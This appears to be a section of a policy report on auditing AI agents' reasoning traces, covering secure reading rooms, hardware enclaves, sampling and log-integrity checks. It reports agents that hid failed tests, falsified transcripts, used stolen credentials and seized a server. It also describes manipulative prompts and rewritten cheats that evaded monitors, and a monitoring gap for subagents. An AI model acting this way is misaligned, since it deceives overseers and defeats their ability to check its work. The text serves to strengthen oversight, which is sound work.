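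Tier 5 allows some public findings because a percentage reveals little about how an unreleased model works. The Hugging Face report is a precedent, since most of the agents it quotes and describes ran on an unreleased model. The ban in Transluce's pilot on publishing anything about internal-only models is stricter than the risk of distillation requires.

The hypothetical audit belongs in tier 4 if the coding agents ran on released models and worked on ordinary software. The auditor would read the raw traces alongside the agents' actions in a data enclave, then take out the rate, the margin of error and perhaps ten short passages. For the simpler question of how often agents claimed success after a failed test, the company could leave out the reasoning. The material would then be less useful for distillation, but it would still have to stay in the enclave because it includes code and customer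 data.

Some transcripts might have to move up to tier 5, because a company often uses a model internally before releasing it, and some of the agents might have been looking for security flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Only those transcripts need the stricter conditions, and the auditor should still sample them. Suppose the company left out 100,000 sensitive transcripts, and 1% of them contained reasoning about hiding a failed test, compared with 0.1% of the other 1,900,000. The auditor would report a rate of 0.1% when the true rate was 0.145%, and would miss more than a third of the cases.

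Transcripts can also move to a lower tier. Once the company has released the model, launched the product and fixed any security flaws, most tier 5 records could go to tier 4. They should go no lower while they contain customers' details, which can remain sensitive for decades. If the auditor only wanted to know how a released model behaves on the billing task, it could run the task itself in tier 3, which would be faster and less risky.

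## Choosing where and how auditors read the traces

The term "secure enclave" can mean either a data enclave of the kind that census offices run or a hardware enclave, a processor feature that encrypts a running program's memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a hardware enclave can keep a cloud provider from seeing what a customer is computing on the provider's machines.

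A company that offers auditors a "secure enclave" may mean a desk in a locked room or a computer that nobody can look inside. Auditors can read text themselves in the locked room, but the sealed computer is useful only if a program can do the reading.

### Why auditors need to read individual traces

Suppose a search program in the hypothetical audit flags a trace containing the sentence "I'll hide the failed tests by default so the page isn't cluttered." The agent was building a results page for engineers, who had asked for this default. In another trace, an agent writes "I'll move Test 17 to the legacy folder, which the nightly run ignores." That could be routine tidying or deliberate concealment, depending on what the agent had learned an hour earlier.

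A person who reads both transcripts in full can usually tell. A program can mislabel both, even if it uses a language model, and the auditor can only find out how often this happens by comparing some of its labels with the text.

Reading also reveals things nobody thought to search for. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, could hardly have searched for falsified transcripts before they knew that agents were falsifying them.

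Statistical offices forbid researchers from looking up individuals, and a company could adapt this rule for an audit. Auditors could open any transcript, but they would not be allowed to search for a named customer or employee or try to work out who someone is.

### Four settings

| Setting | What it protects | From whom | What the auditor cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company premises | The traces | Outside attackers, and auditors who might copy text in bulk | Work without the company's knowledge, or keep a copy |
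| Remote desktop | The traces | Auditors who might download files, but not those who photograph the screen | Keep a copy, or easily talk to the engineers |
| Submitted code | The traces | The auditor | Read a trace |
| Hardware enclave | The traces, and the auditor's questions or software | The machine's operator, and each party from the other | Look inside while the program runs |

On company premises, the auditor uses the company's own computers in a secure room to read the traces. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already work this way. Banks must give European Central Bank inspectors a lockable room, workstations and read-only access to the relevant systems. In American patent lawsuits, one side's experts can read the other side's source code on a secured computer at a lawyer's office. They cannot take copies, and every inspection is logged. This arrangement works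 even though the two sides in a lawsuit trust each other less than most auditors and AI companies do.

Working on site also helps auditors understand what they are reading, because they can ask the engineer who set up a task about a puzzling trace. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting caused the company's systems to misclassify its internal agents' traffic, making those agents much less likely to be monitored. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

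But visiting auditors may overhear things unrelated to the audit and take that knowledge to their next job. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an auditor can join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must already wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Auditors also worry that the company can watch what they search for and learn how they detect deception.

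A remote desktop shows the auditor a picture of a screen while the traces stay on the company's server. The NORC Data Enclave works in a similar way. This saves auditors travel, which matters because there are so few of them, but it also opens a route from the internet into the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues note that stolen login details are one of the most common ways attackers get into an organisation, and that leaked access keys can keep working for months.

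The company also can't see whether the auditor is holding a phone. The 78 agent transcripts that Xiao and colleagues used to train a model contain roughly 2.5 million words. Copying them by hand at 20 words a minute would take more than 2,000 hours, about a working year. Photographing them at one 500-word screen every five seconds would take about seven hours. Collecting phones at the door therefore does more to prevent distillation than banning notes, but a company can't enforce a phone ban in an auditor's home.

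According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo Research thinks evaluators need to read raw traces in bulk when they test a model at different points in training. Apollo suggests that they do so on machines the developer controls, with a cap on how fast data can leave. The cap would slow down someone trying to send out an archive, but it wouldn't stop them from photographing the screen.

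With submitted code, the auditor writes an analysis and the company runs it on the traces, as OpenSAFELY does with patient records. Even a dishonest auditor would learn only what the company released. This method suits questions about actions, such as how often agents claimed success after a test had failed. For questions about reasoning, the code could include a language model that labels each trace.

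However, the auditor could not check the labels, and the count might include the results page with its hidden tests. If the auditor's code printed the doubtful passages for someone to read, the company would again have to decide how to let an outsider read traces. The auditor would also have to trust the company to run the right code and return the real result. A hardware enclave can help with this.

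### How a hardware enclave works

Suppose the auditor wants to run a search program on the company's traces without showing the program to the company, and the company will not give the auditor the traces. They could use a hardware enclave, which works as follows in the account that Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) give in *Double Blind Evals*:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
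2. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a new temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. As each layer of software loads, the machine measures it by calculating a hash, a short string that would be different if anyone had altered the software.
4. The chip signs a report that contains these measurements. This is attestation. Each party first sends a random number that the report must include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
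5. A measurement shows that the software has not changed, but it does not show what the software does. The developers therefore publish the source code and make the builds reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file with the same measurement.
6. Each party compares the report with the measurements it expects. If they all match, the company sends in the traces and the auditor sends in the search program, over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.

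Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the chip's firmware, so both parties have to trust the manufacturer. They also have to trust the program, because attestation only identifies which program is running, and a correctly identified program could still send every trace to an outsider.

Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover these too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes current hardware in which Intel's TDX feature protects the main processor's memory, NVIDIA's equivalent extends the protection to the GPU, and the system encrypts the data that passes between them. *Attestable Audits* (2025) reports a prototype that ran AI safety tests in an enclave without a GPU, at 21.7 times the cost of running them on an ordinary GPU.

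### Google's double-blind pilot

Evaluators could keep their test questions out of a company's training data by running the model themselves, but companies rarely share the weights. On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced an alternative in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Google DeepMind had let outside evaluators test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model, inside a hardware enclave that hid the questions from Google and the weights from the evaluators.

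AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, carried out the first test using reserve questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests run by the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute carried out a second test with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

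The enclave was a Google Cloud machine with Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. It ran PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined that executes code only after both parties have approved it. Each party can hide parts of its code from the other. To prevent leaks, a tool checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network.

OpenMined had tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used only public material, with the old model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. With everyone on a call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which transferring the material and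 running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds.

In 2026, the human work still took more effort than the computing. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. They put the computing overhead at less than 5%, a figure from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements rather than from the pilot. They published no scores for Gemini. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale figures.

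The pilot also fell short of its design. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source components would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders could not reproduce the build of the enclave's operating system, because building it requires private signing keys. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI had to trust the company whose model it was testing more than the method is meant to require.

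The pilot involved none of Google's existing records, which is its most important limit for an audit of traces. Nobody at AVERI read a transcript of a Google agent at work. The diagram of the method shows only aggregate scores leaving the enclave, but AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's individual answers themselves. These were answers to AVERI's own questions, and Google risked little by releasing them.

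The method would suit tier 3, in which auditors run their own secret tests, if the company agreed to release the raw traces along with the answers. It doesn't solve the problem of the 2,000,000 transcripts, because the company already has those and is trying to keep the text in-house.

### A design for looking inside the model

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has proposed using enclaves to let auditors study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the design in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave for Pour Demain's trial, so they have an interest in its success. The auditor brings test questions and the code to run them, and the AI company brings the model. Inside the enclave, the auditor can record the model's internal activity and alter it to see how the answers change.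 Limits on the data the auditor can take out are meant to prevent anyone from reconstructing the model.

In the trial, Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters, while recording its internal activity. The enclave added 33 to 38% to the running time, compared with 5 to 7% for ordinary use. The recording tool disables a shortcut that normally sends the GPU many instructions at once, so more messages cross the encrypted link between the processors. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could reduce this slowdown.

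*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which proposes a very similar architecture, calls the enclave technology ready for production but says the layer that gives auditors access to the model's internals still has to be built and tested. Such a system could support the activation monitoring that Pachocki recommends, and it might show whether an agent knew that a test had failed when its trace does not mention the failure. The auditor would have to run the model again, though, because a stored transcript does not record the network's activity.

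### Why encryption cannot stop a reader

Auditors can read a trace only after it is decrypted. Once it is on a screen, they can remember it, write it down or photograph it, and no processor can undo that. Trask and colleagues say an enclave often needs an operating system with the screen, keyboard and mouse disabled, because any of these could let information out or let someone interfere. To show an auditor a trace, the enclave would have to send the text to an outside computer, where the enclave no longer protects it.

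Hardware encryption can protect the traces on their way to the auditor, for instance from an employee of the cloud provider. To protect them from the auditor, the company has to use other means, such as vetting, contracts and a supervised reading room. Alternatively, it can have an AI model read the traces so that no person sees the text.

### Letting an AI read the traces

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026), of the British research funding agency ARIA, proposes this for private material in general. An AI model in a hardware enclave examines the owner's files and answers an outsider's questions, but it can answer only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so a session limited to about 40 questions can reveal at most about 80 bits, far too little to reconstruct a file.

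Rowstron tested a prototype on the code published with 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. The model checked five properties of each codebase, including whether it implemented the system that the paper described. Rowstron also gave the model code that did not belong to the paper, and reports that the model correctly distinguished it from the paper's own code.

Before a session begins, the owner must commit to a list of hashes, one for each file. The enclave stops the audit if a file does not match its hash, so the owner can't quietly swap files halfway through. But the owner chooses the files, and could plant instructions in them for the model to ignore problems. Although the system does not prevent this, it keeps a signed record of what the model read, which investigators could later use to prove that the owner cheated.

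For the hypothetical audit, 80 bits would be more than enough to report how many transcripts contained reasoning about hiding a failed test. The auditor could first ask whether the number exceeded 1,000,000, then keep halving the range. Twenty-one true-or-false answers would give the exact count. However, the prototype's suggested limit of 50 file reads or searches per question would prevent a full count, because the model could open at most 2,000 transcripts in a session, or one in a thousand. A company could raise that limit without releasing any more bits.

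The number might be badly wrong, since even an accurate model can raise more false alarms than true ones when such reasoning is rare. An auditor who could read a sample of the flagged traces would soon notice. With *Agentic Witnessing*, the auditor gets no explanation for any answer. The model writes one but encrypts it so that only the owner of the files, here the company under audit, can read it.

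Reasoning traces are also unusually risky for a model to read. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack were testing ways to deceive an automated scorer, so an agent's text could mislead the model in the enclave even if the company had planted nothing.

The choice of model raises another problem. One version of *Agentic Witnessing* runs a small model entirely inside the enclave. The other sends material to a stronger model elsewhere, such as Gemini or GPT, through the file owner's account. An AI company is unlikely to send its raw traces to a competitor, and an auditor would have reason to doubt a verdict from the company's own model. Running a strong open-weight model in a GPU enclave would avoid both problems.

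*Auditor in a box*, a proposal with a basic working prototype, uses an open-weight model and gives people a larger role. An evaluator, such as a METR employee, would first examine the company's data and code to find questions worth asking, then turn a question into a program that both sides approve. The program would run regularly in an enclave and release very little information, perhaps one bit a week. The evaluator would return occasionally to check that the program was still connected to the company's real systems and look for new questions.

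If the program flagged something by mistake, the company could submit evidence inside the enclave to clear itself. With an open-weight model, however, the company could practise on its own copy until it found text that reliably fooled the model. People would have a chance to notice this during the auditor's return visits.

A program that flags transcripts could work well for traces after people have done a first audit. Once the auditor had read enough transcripts to know how often the program was wrong, the auditor could have it report each week whether the share of flagged transcripts had risen above a set level. The auditor would need to read more transcripts whenever the company changed models, since a new model may describe the same behaviour in different words.

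### Physical attacks on enclave memory

In October 2025 researchers in the United States disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on hardware enclaves, which are also called trusted execution environments (TEEs). Someone must install a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could build their version of the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

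The attack broke Intel's and AMD's latest server protections. On fully updated Intel machines, the researchers obtained the secret keys used for attestation, so they could sign reports for software that had never run in an enclave. They also ran AI programs without protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation check for GPUs. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes a similar attack from the same year, Battering RAM, and traces both to how current processors encrypt memory, which only new hardware can fully fix.

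Intel (2025) responded that its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for most customers, who worry about internet hackers and can rely on the cloud provider's guards to keep strangers away from the servers. However, some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from an older generation of AMD server chips.

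In an audit, though, the company under scrutiny or its cloud partner may control physical access to the servers. With that access, a company could forge a report that the auditor's program had run on the real traces, supply whatever result it liked, and read the auditor's secret questions. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would need the chip manufacturer's help to break an enclave's guarantees, but TEE.fail suggests that a determined provider could do it alone.

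There is no sign that Google tried anything of the kind in the pilot, and it would have risked its reputation to learn a few test questions. But Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation. Chuang and colleagues mention new services that confirm a machine is in a secure data centre, but these don't help an auditor whose concern is the data centre's owner. If a result could seriously damage the company, the enclave should be on a machine run by an organisation that neither the company nor the auditor controls, much as NORC hosts other organisations' confidential data.

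### A setting for the hypothetical audit

The auditor should inspect the coding agents' transcripts, and run the search program, in a supervised room on the company's premises. The program can search all 2,000,000 transcripts, which no team of people could do, and the auditor can read some of them in full to check for the program's mistakes. A remote desktop would allow the same work, but nothing would stop someone from photographing enough text to train a model.

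Before the visit, auditors would write the search program and test it on practice traces. In the room, they would hand over their phones and use computers with no internet connection. They could open any transcript and see the agent's actions alongside its reasoning, but could not change the records. If the program flagged the agent for hiding failed tests on a results page, an auditor could read the transcript, see that engineers had asked the agent to hide them, and correct the program before rerunning it. Auditors could ask the engineers about any transcript they didn't understand.

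A smaller team could read any tier 5 transcripts in the same room, so the company would not have to build a second system for a few sensitive records.

The main disadvantage is that the company could see the auditor's program and which transcripts the auditor opened. A hardware enclave would hide the program reliably only if an independent organisation ran the machine, and the company would then have to send all 2,000,000 transcripts off its premises. For a first audit, the agreement should instead forbid the company from training on the auditor's search methods, and the auditor should keep a few tests secret to use on the next model.

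## Sampling traces and checking that the record is complete

The auditor in the supervised room has 2,000,000 transcripts and a search program, but far too little time to read them all, so the auditor has to work from samples. The auditor must also check whether the company has supplied the whole record, because even a very good sample will give the wrong answer if someone has already removed the worst transcripts.

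### How many transcripts to read

Suppose agents wrote about hiding a failed test in 1 transcript in 10,000, or 200 in the whole archive. If p is that rate, the chance that n random transcripts include none of these cases is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a sample of 30,000 transcripts, that is about 95%.

An auditor needs a much smaller sample to find a more common behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, looked for agents that weakened the checks on their work without permission. It found severe cases in 1.9% of the sessions from a public dataset. At that rate, about 160 random transcripts would give the same 95% chance of including at least one case. But the auditor doesn't know the rate beforehand, so they need a sample large enough to find the rarest behaviour that would matter.

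People could not read all 30,000 transcripts. At an average of 40,000 tokens, or roughly 30,000 words, each transcript would take a careful reader about two hours, and the whole sample would take one person more than 30 years. Some would take far longer, because agent transcripts can have hundreds of thousands of tokens each, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*.

The auditor could instead have a language model read and label each transcript first. If the model catches 70% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the auditor needs about 42,800 transcripts for a 95% chance of at least one true flag. On average, that sample would produce 3 true flags and 43 false ones. One person could read all 46 flagged transcripts in a little over two weeks.

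Three cases show that the behaviour happens, but they are too few to estimate its frequency precisely. An archive with anywhere from roughly 40 to 590 cases could easily produce three true flags. The auditor could instead run the AI reader on all 2,000,000 transcripts, which would produce about 140 true flags and 2,000 false ones. Three people could read a random 300 of the flagged transcripts in five weeks. If 20 of those were true flags, the estimate would narrow to between about 130 and 310 cases, provided that the AI reader catches 70% of cases.

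Auditors can save even more time by choosing where to look. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend sampling rare but important categories at a higher rate. In the hypothetical audit, a script had already found 6,000 runs in which the agent claimed success and left out a failed test. If 150 of the 200 cases were among those runs, a random sample of 120 of the 6,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one case. Three people could read 120 runs in two weeks without AI help.

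The auditor would still have to sample the other transcripts, because the remaining 50 cases would be among them. The auditor also needs to estimate a separate rate for each group, and can then combine the rates, weighted by group size. Pooling the samples without weighting them would make the behaviour look much more common than it is.

### What a finding of "none" would mean

Even if every flag were a false alarm, the auditor could not report that no agent had written about hiding a failed test. When careful readers find no cases in n random transcripts, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 30,000 transcripts, that limit is 1 in 10,000, so the archive could still contain almost 200 cases.

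Because the AI misses 30% of cases, having it read 42,800 transcripts is equivalent to reading about 30,000 without missing any cases. If it actually misses 65%, the chance of at least one true flag falls from 95% to 78%, and a finding of "none" would be compatible with up to 400 cases. The auditor should publish the highest rate of cases compatible with the result, along with the AI's catch rate and how the auditor measured it.

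### How accurate AI readers are

The assumed catch rate of 70% is realistic. Charnock and colleagues report that in METR's tests, monitors caught 52% of cases on average without access to the agents' reasoning and 80% with it. They also report that Anthropic's training monitors reliably detected about 90% of a set of known cheats.

The assumed false-flag rate of 0.1% is much more optimistic than the 5% used in METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). In those tests, agents did software tasks, some with a hidden side task. A monitor scored each transcript, and METR set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of innocent runs. At that rate, and with an 80% catch rate, the auditor would need about 37,400 transcripts and would get 3 true flags among nearly 1,900. Reading all the flagged transcripts would take one person about two years. A stricter threshold would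 reduce the false alarms, but the monitor would also miss more real cases.

A second AI reader can help remove false flags. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Anthropic's Opus 5 judged each session, then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol argued as strongly as it could that each severe flag was wrong before deciding whether to overturn it. If a second reader like this dismissed 95% of the false flags in the example and kept 90% of the true ones, about 41,600 transcripts would produce 3 true flags and roughly 100 false ones. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because models tend to make some of the same mistakes. A second reader that sees only flagged transcripts also can't catch anything the first one missed.

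Auditors need large test sets to confirm a low false-flag rate. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested monitors on 50 transcripts that warranted an alert and 50 that did not, for each of its benchmarks. That is reasonable for comparing monitors, but a monitor with no false flags in 50 innocent transcripts could still have a false-flag rate of almost 6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an auditor would need about 3,000 innocent transcripts with no false flags.

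To measure the catch rate, the auditor needs transcripts known to contain the behaviour. METR had no such collection for its own monitors, so it built the one described in *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025). People reviewed the transcripts, which include cheating, deliberate underperformance and ordinary honest work. An auditor could mix 100 known cases into the sample without marking them. If the AI reader flagged 70 of them, its catch rate on cases like these would probably be between 60% and 79%.

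The known cases used to test an AI reader have to resemble real cases, including subtle ones. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), monitors had to detect when something had influenced a model's behaviour. Their detection rates in three settings were 46, 11 and 42 percentage points higher when the influence was explicit than when it was implicit. An AI reader tested only on sentences like "I'll hide this failure" might do much worse on "I'll move Test 17 to the legacy folder."

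*Misalignment classifiers* points out that some transcripts are hard even for people to label. Two people should therefore label the test cases separately and report how often they disagree.

AI readers do worst against text meant to fool them. According to Charnock and colleagues, simple manipulative prompts reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors during METR's visit to the company, even after METR had warned a monitor about the attack. In a separate test, Anthropic let a model see the monitor's reasoning and rewrite its cheats repeatedly, after which about 40% of the cheats fell below the threshold for a serious flag. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard, and ordinary coding agents would not usually get so many attempts. But a catch rate measured on cooperative examples does not show how well the reader would catch an agent trying to evade it.

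### How auditors use AI readers now

Searching for keywords takes little effort, but it misses a lot. Dubois and colleagues investigated why models had done badly on a set of hacking exercises and found that some had refused to carry out key steps. They found a few refusals by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". When they read the transcripts, they found others that used none of those words. The wording also varied between generations of models.

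Auditors now use software that applies a language model to the whole collection. Transluce's Docent turns a vague description such as "cheating" into detailed instructions that an AI judge uses to count how often the behaviour occurs. People can label individual runs and refine the instructions. Meridian Labs' Inspect Scout can scan thousands of transcripts and compare its labels with people's. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built its own tool to search its old test transcripts for cheating.

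The Hugging Face investigation shows what can go wrong when auditors depend on AI readers and have little time to check them. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to run twelve searches over about 1,300 transcripts, and estimate that their analysis used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages that were often hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

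Other errors affected the findings more directly. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human produced ten hits, of which three to six were real. The first search for deception missed the agents' falsified outputs completely. A later search, designed to find tampering, still missed falsification by the agent that had started the main message board. Under a narrow definition, the team estimated that about 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, and under a looser one, about 50%.

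Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked another Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first Sol agent might have overstated the concern. The team saw no sign that Sol had lied, but was not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

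Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. An auditor with several weeks could do better by using a reader from a developer other than the one under audit and by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts. That sample would probably miss a case as rare as 1 in 10,000, but it could reveal categories of behaviour that nobody had told the reader to look for.

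### Finding missing transcripts

A random sample can't reveal what was never in the archive. METR found that Anthropic's monitoring had missed all calls to subagents, which another agent launches to do part of a task. If a company built its archive from records with a similar gap, the auditor could read every transcript in it and never learn that the subagents existed.

The auditor can look for gaps by comparing the transcripts with a separate record of what the agents did. The Hugging Face team had the contents of the agents' message board, so it picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The AI agent found the exact action for 93. The team believes that another six came from agents in its set, some from periods when a transcript had stopped early or a reset had wiped the agent's recent activity. One message was left unexplained,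 so agents missing from the set could still account for up to about 5% of the messages. The team estimated that the transcripts were missing a little under 10% of the board's activity in total.

The test had already revealed gaps in an earlier, smaller set of transcripts. OpenAI's staff had assembled that set by searching for signs of the break-in, and the team could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the attack to it. OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and found 6. The larger set came from a simpler search, which made it much easier to judge what might be missing.

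In the hypothetical audit, the company's code repository could take the place of the message board, because it records every change to the software. If an auditor picked 300 changes at random and found a transcript for every one, they could be 95% confident that less than 1% of all changes were missing transcripts. But this check would probably not expose a company that had removed only the 200 worst transcripts. The auditor should also trace changes that skipped or deleted a test, because those changes would remain in the repository even after someone had removed their transcripts.

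Auditors can also compare the transcripts with the company's computing records. If the transcripts contain 80 billion tokens and the usage records, counted the same way, show 90 billion, the missing 10 billion could fill 250,000 transcripts of average length. This comparison can reveal that a whole team's or month's transcripts are missing, but 200 transcripts contain only about 0.01% of the tokens, and ordinary counting errors could easily hide a difference that small. METR has also found that companies vary in how thoroughly they track their internal computing, so some may not have good enough records.

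### Preventing selective supply

An auditor should choose the sample, because a company that chooses it can leave out the worst cases without altering any transcripts. The company would first commit to a complete list of transcripts and their hashes, as file owners do in *Agentic Witnessing*, and the auditor would then draw from the list at random. Otherwise the company could edit or remove transcripts after seeing which ones the auditor had drawn.

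The auditor can test whether the list is complete by planting runs. Before the audit, and without telling the staff who manage the archive, the auditor could have the company's agents do 30 tasks that lead them to write about hiding a failed test. If someone had been removing half of such transcripts, the chance that all 30 would survive is about one in a billion. The planted runs must look like ordinary work, or staff could recognize them and leave them in. Someone at the company would have to help set them up, and the auditor would have to exclude them from the final count.

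METR used a similar method on Anthropic's live monitoring, but planted runs have yet to feature in a published audit of a trace archive.

### Checking that the traces are genuine

A company could supply summaries and call them raw traces. The simplest check is to compare lengths, since usage records may show how many tokens of reasoning the model wrote in each run. If the record shows 12,000 tokens and the supplied trace has 900, the auditor should ask why. The company could pad the summaries to match the recorded length, so the auditor should also compare the supplied traces with raw traces from the auditor's own tests of the same model.

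Rerunning the original prompts would be a stronger check. Models generate text partly at random, so even a genuine trace would rarely be reproduced exactly. The auditor could instead rerun several hundred prompts and compare the new traces with the supplied ones on length and on how often they contain admissions. With deeper access, the auditor could have the model calculate how likely it was to write each word of the supplied trace. A passage that someone had rewritten would probably contain many unlikely words. Without access to the main model, the Hugging Face team could do neither for most of its transcripts.

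Signed logs can reveal that a transcript was later edited or deleted. The company's system would number each transcript, hash it and sign the hash as soon as the run ended, then send the signed hash to an outside organisation, which would never see the text. An edited transcript would no longer match its hash, and a deleted one would leave a gap in the numbers. But signed logs cannot show that the company logged every run, or that a transcript was genuine when the company signed it.

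*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check that an output came from the right model. While the model runs, the company hashes some of the model's intermediate calculations and sends the hashes to the customer. The customer later picks parts of the calculation at random, and a hardware enclave repeats them and compares the results. The customer never sees the model's weights. Jin and colleagues tested the method on several open models. An auditor could use it only to check runs made after the company had installed it.

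The agents may also have altered the record. In the Hugging Face transcripts, some displayed commands had never run. A signature would not have helped, because the system would have signed the false output. Agents had also gained control of the server that held the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied its contents. The team thought the agents were unlikely to have deleted or changed messages, but could not rule it out. In the hypothetical audit, the auditor could compare the test results in a transcript with the test server's logs, as long as the agents could not write to that server.

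| Problem | Check | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Missing logs | Trace known actions to transcripts | Used in the Hugging Face investigation |
| Missing logs | Compare token counts with computing records | Proposed |
| Selective supply | Auditor draws a random sample from a fixed list | OpenAI has agreed to let METR sample records from one training run; the fixed list is only proposed |
| Selective supply | Plant test runs and look for them in the archive | Proposed for archives; METR used a similar method on Anthropic's monitoring |
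| Summaries supplied as raw traces | Compare lengths with usage records; rerun prompts | Proposed |
| Later editing or deletion | Signed logs, with hashes held outside the company | Proposed |
| Tampering by agents | Search for false outputs and compare them with other logs | Search used in the Hugging Face investigation; comparison proposed |

A company determined to deceive the auditor could defeat several of these checks, because it also controls the repository, the computing records and the system that signs the logs. It would have to keep all of them consistent, which becomes harder as the auditor compares more records and gives less notice. Brundage and colleagues think auditors can rule out serious deception only at the highest of their four assurance levels. Until that level is feasible, an audit report should list the checks the auditor made and state which records came only from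 the company.

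## Checking what leaves the secure environment

By the end of the visit, the auditor in the supervised room has tables, notes and passages from traces. Someone has to check all of this for confidential information before it leaves. Statistical offices have detailed methods for checking tables, and most of these would work in an audit. They offer much less guidance on checking quotations, which are often the auditor's best evidence.

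Output checking covers more than the finished report. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) tells researchers to submit for review their notes, programs and graphs, and even a statement that an effect was positive. Auditors should expect the same, because a search program they write in the secure environment may contain phrases from the reasoning traces.

### How a table can give someone away

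If a table shows that two people in a village have a rare disease, each can identify the other, and their neighbours may guess both. Data holders therefore set a minimum count for each cell. According to UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, updated in January 2026, researchers using its health records may not take out any count below 10, including zero, in a table, chart or text. *Issue Paper on Disclosure Review for Information Products with Qualitative Research Findings* (Pascale, Willimack and colleagues, 2020) gives the Census Bureau's minimums for interview studies of businesses: 3 businesses for a national count, 10 for a state and 20 for a smaller area.

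These thresholds are partly convention. Ritchie (2022) calls the choice of threshold an unsolved problem in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*. Data holders can also vary the rules by how sensitive the records are, as England's Department for Education does for data about children in care (DfE, 2024).

A table cell can meet the minimum number of contributors and still expose one of them. Suppose twelve firms in a region have total sales of £100 million, and one of them accounts for £95 million. Publishing the total comes close to publishing that firm's sales. Dominance rules prevent this by limiting how much of a published total can come from one or a few contributors.

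Differencing means subtracting one result from another to learn about whoever is in only one of them. If one table gives the total pay of a firm's 750 employees and another gives the total for everyone except the director, anyone can work out the director's salary. The Census Bureau calls the leftover group an implicit sample. In its example, a sample of 1,270 observations and a subsample of 750 leave an implicit sample of 520, which may have to pass the same tests as the other two. Researchers must look for implicit samples in the current request, their earlier releases and other people's published statistics.

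Safe Researcher Training (2025), a British course, also covers class disclosure, which can happen when everyone in a group has the same result. If a released table shows that all 30 patients at a clinic tested positive, any reader who knows a patient there learns that patient's result.

### Fixed rules and trained judgement

The HBS, which gives researchers access to health data in Northern Ireland, rejects any output that breaks its rules (HBS, 2026). *Quantitative Data*, an online guide to output checking, reports that major research enclaves elsewhere in the UK treat the rules as a starting point. A researcher can ask for an exception by showing that an output is important and doesn't identify anyone, and a trained checker decides. Alves and Ritchie, in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, note that statisticians often regard this approach as the gold standard, but some agencies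 think it would take too much work.

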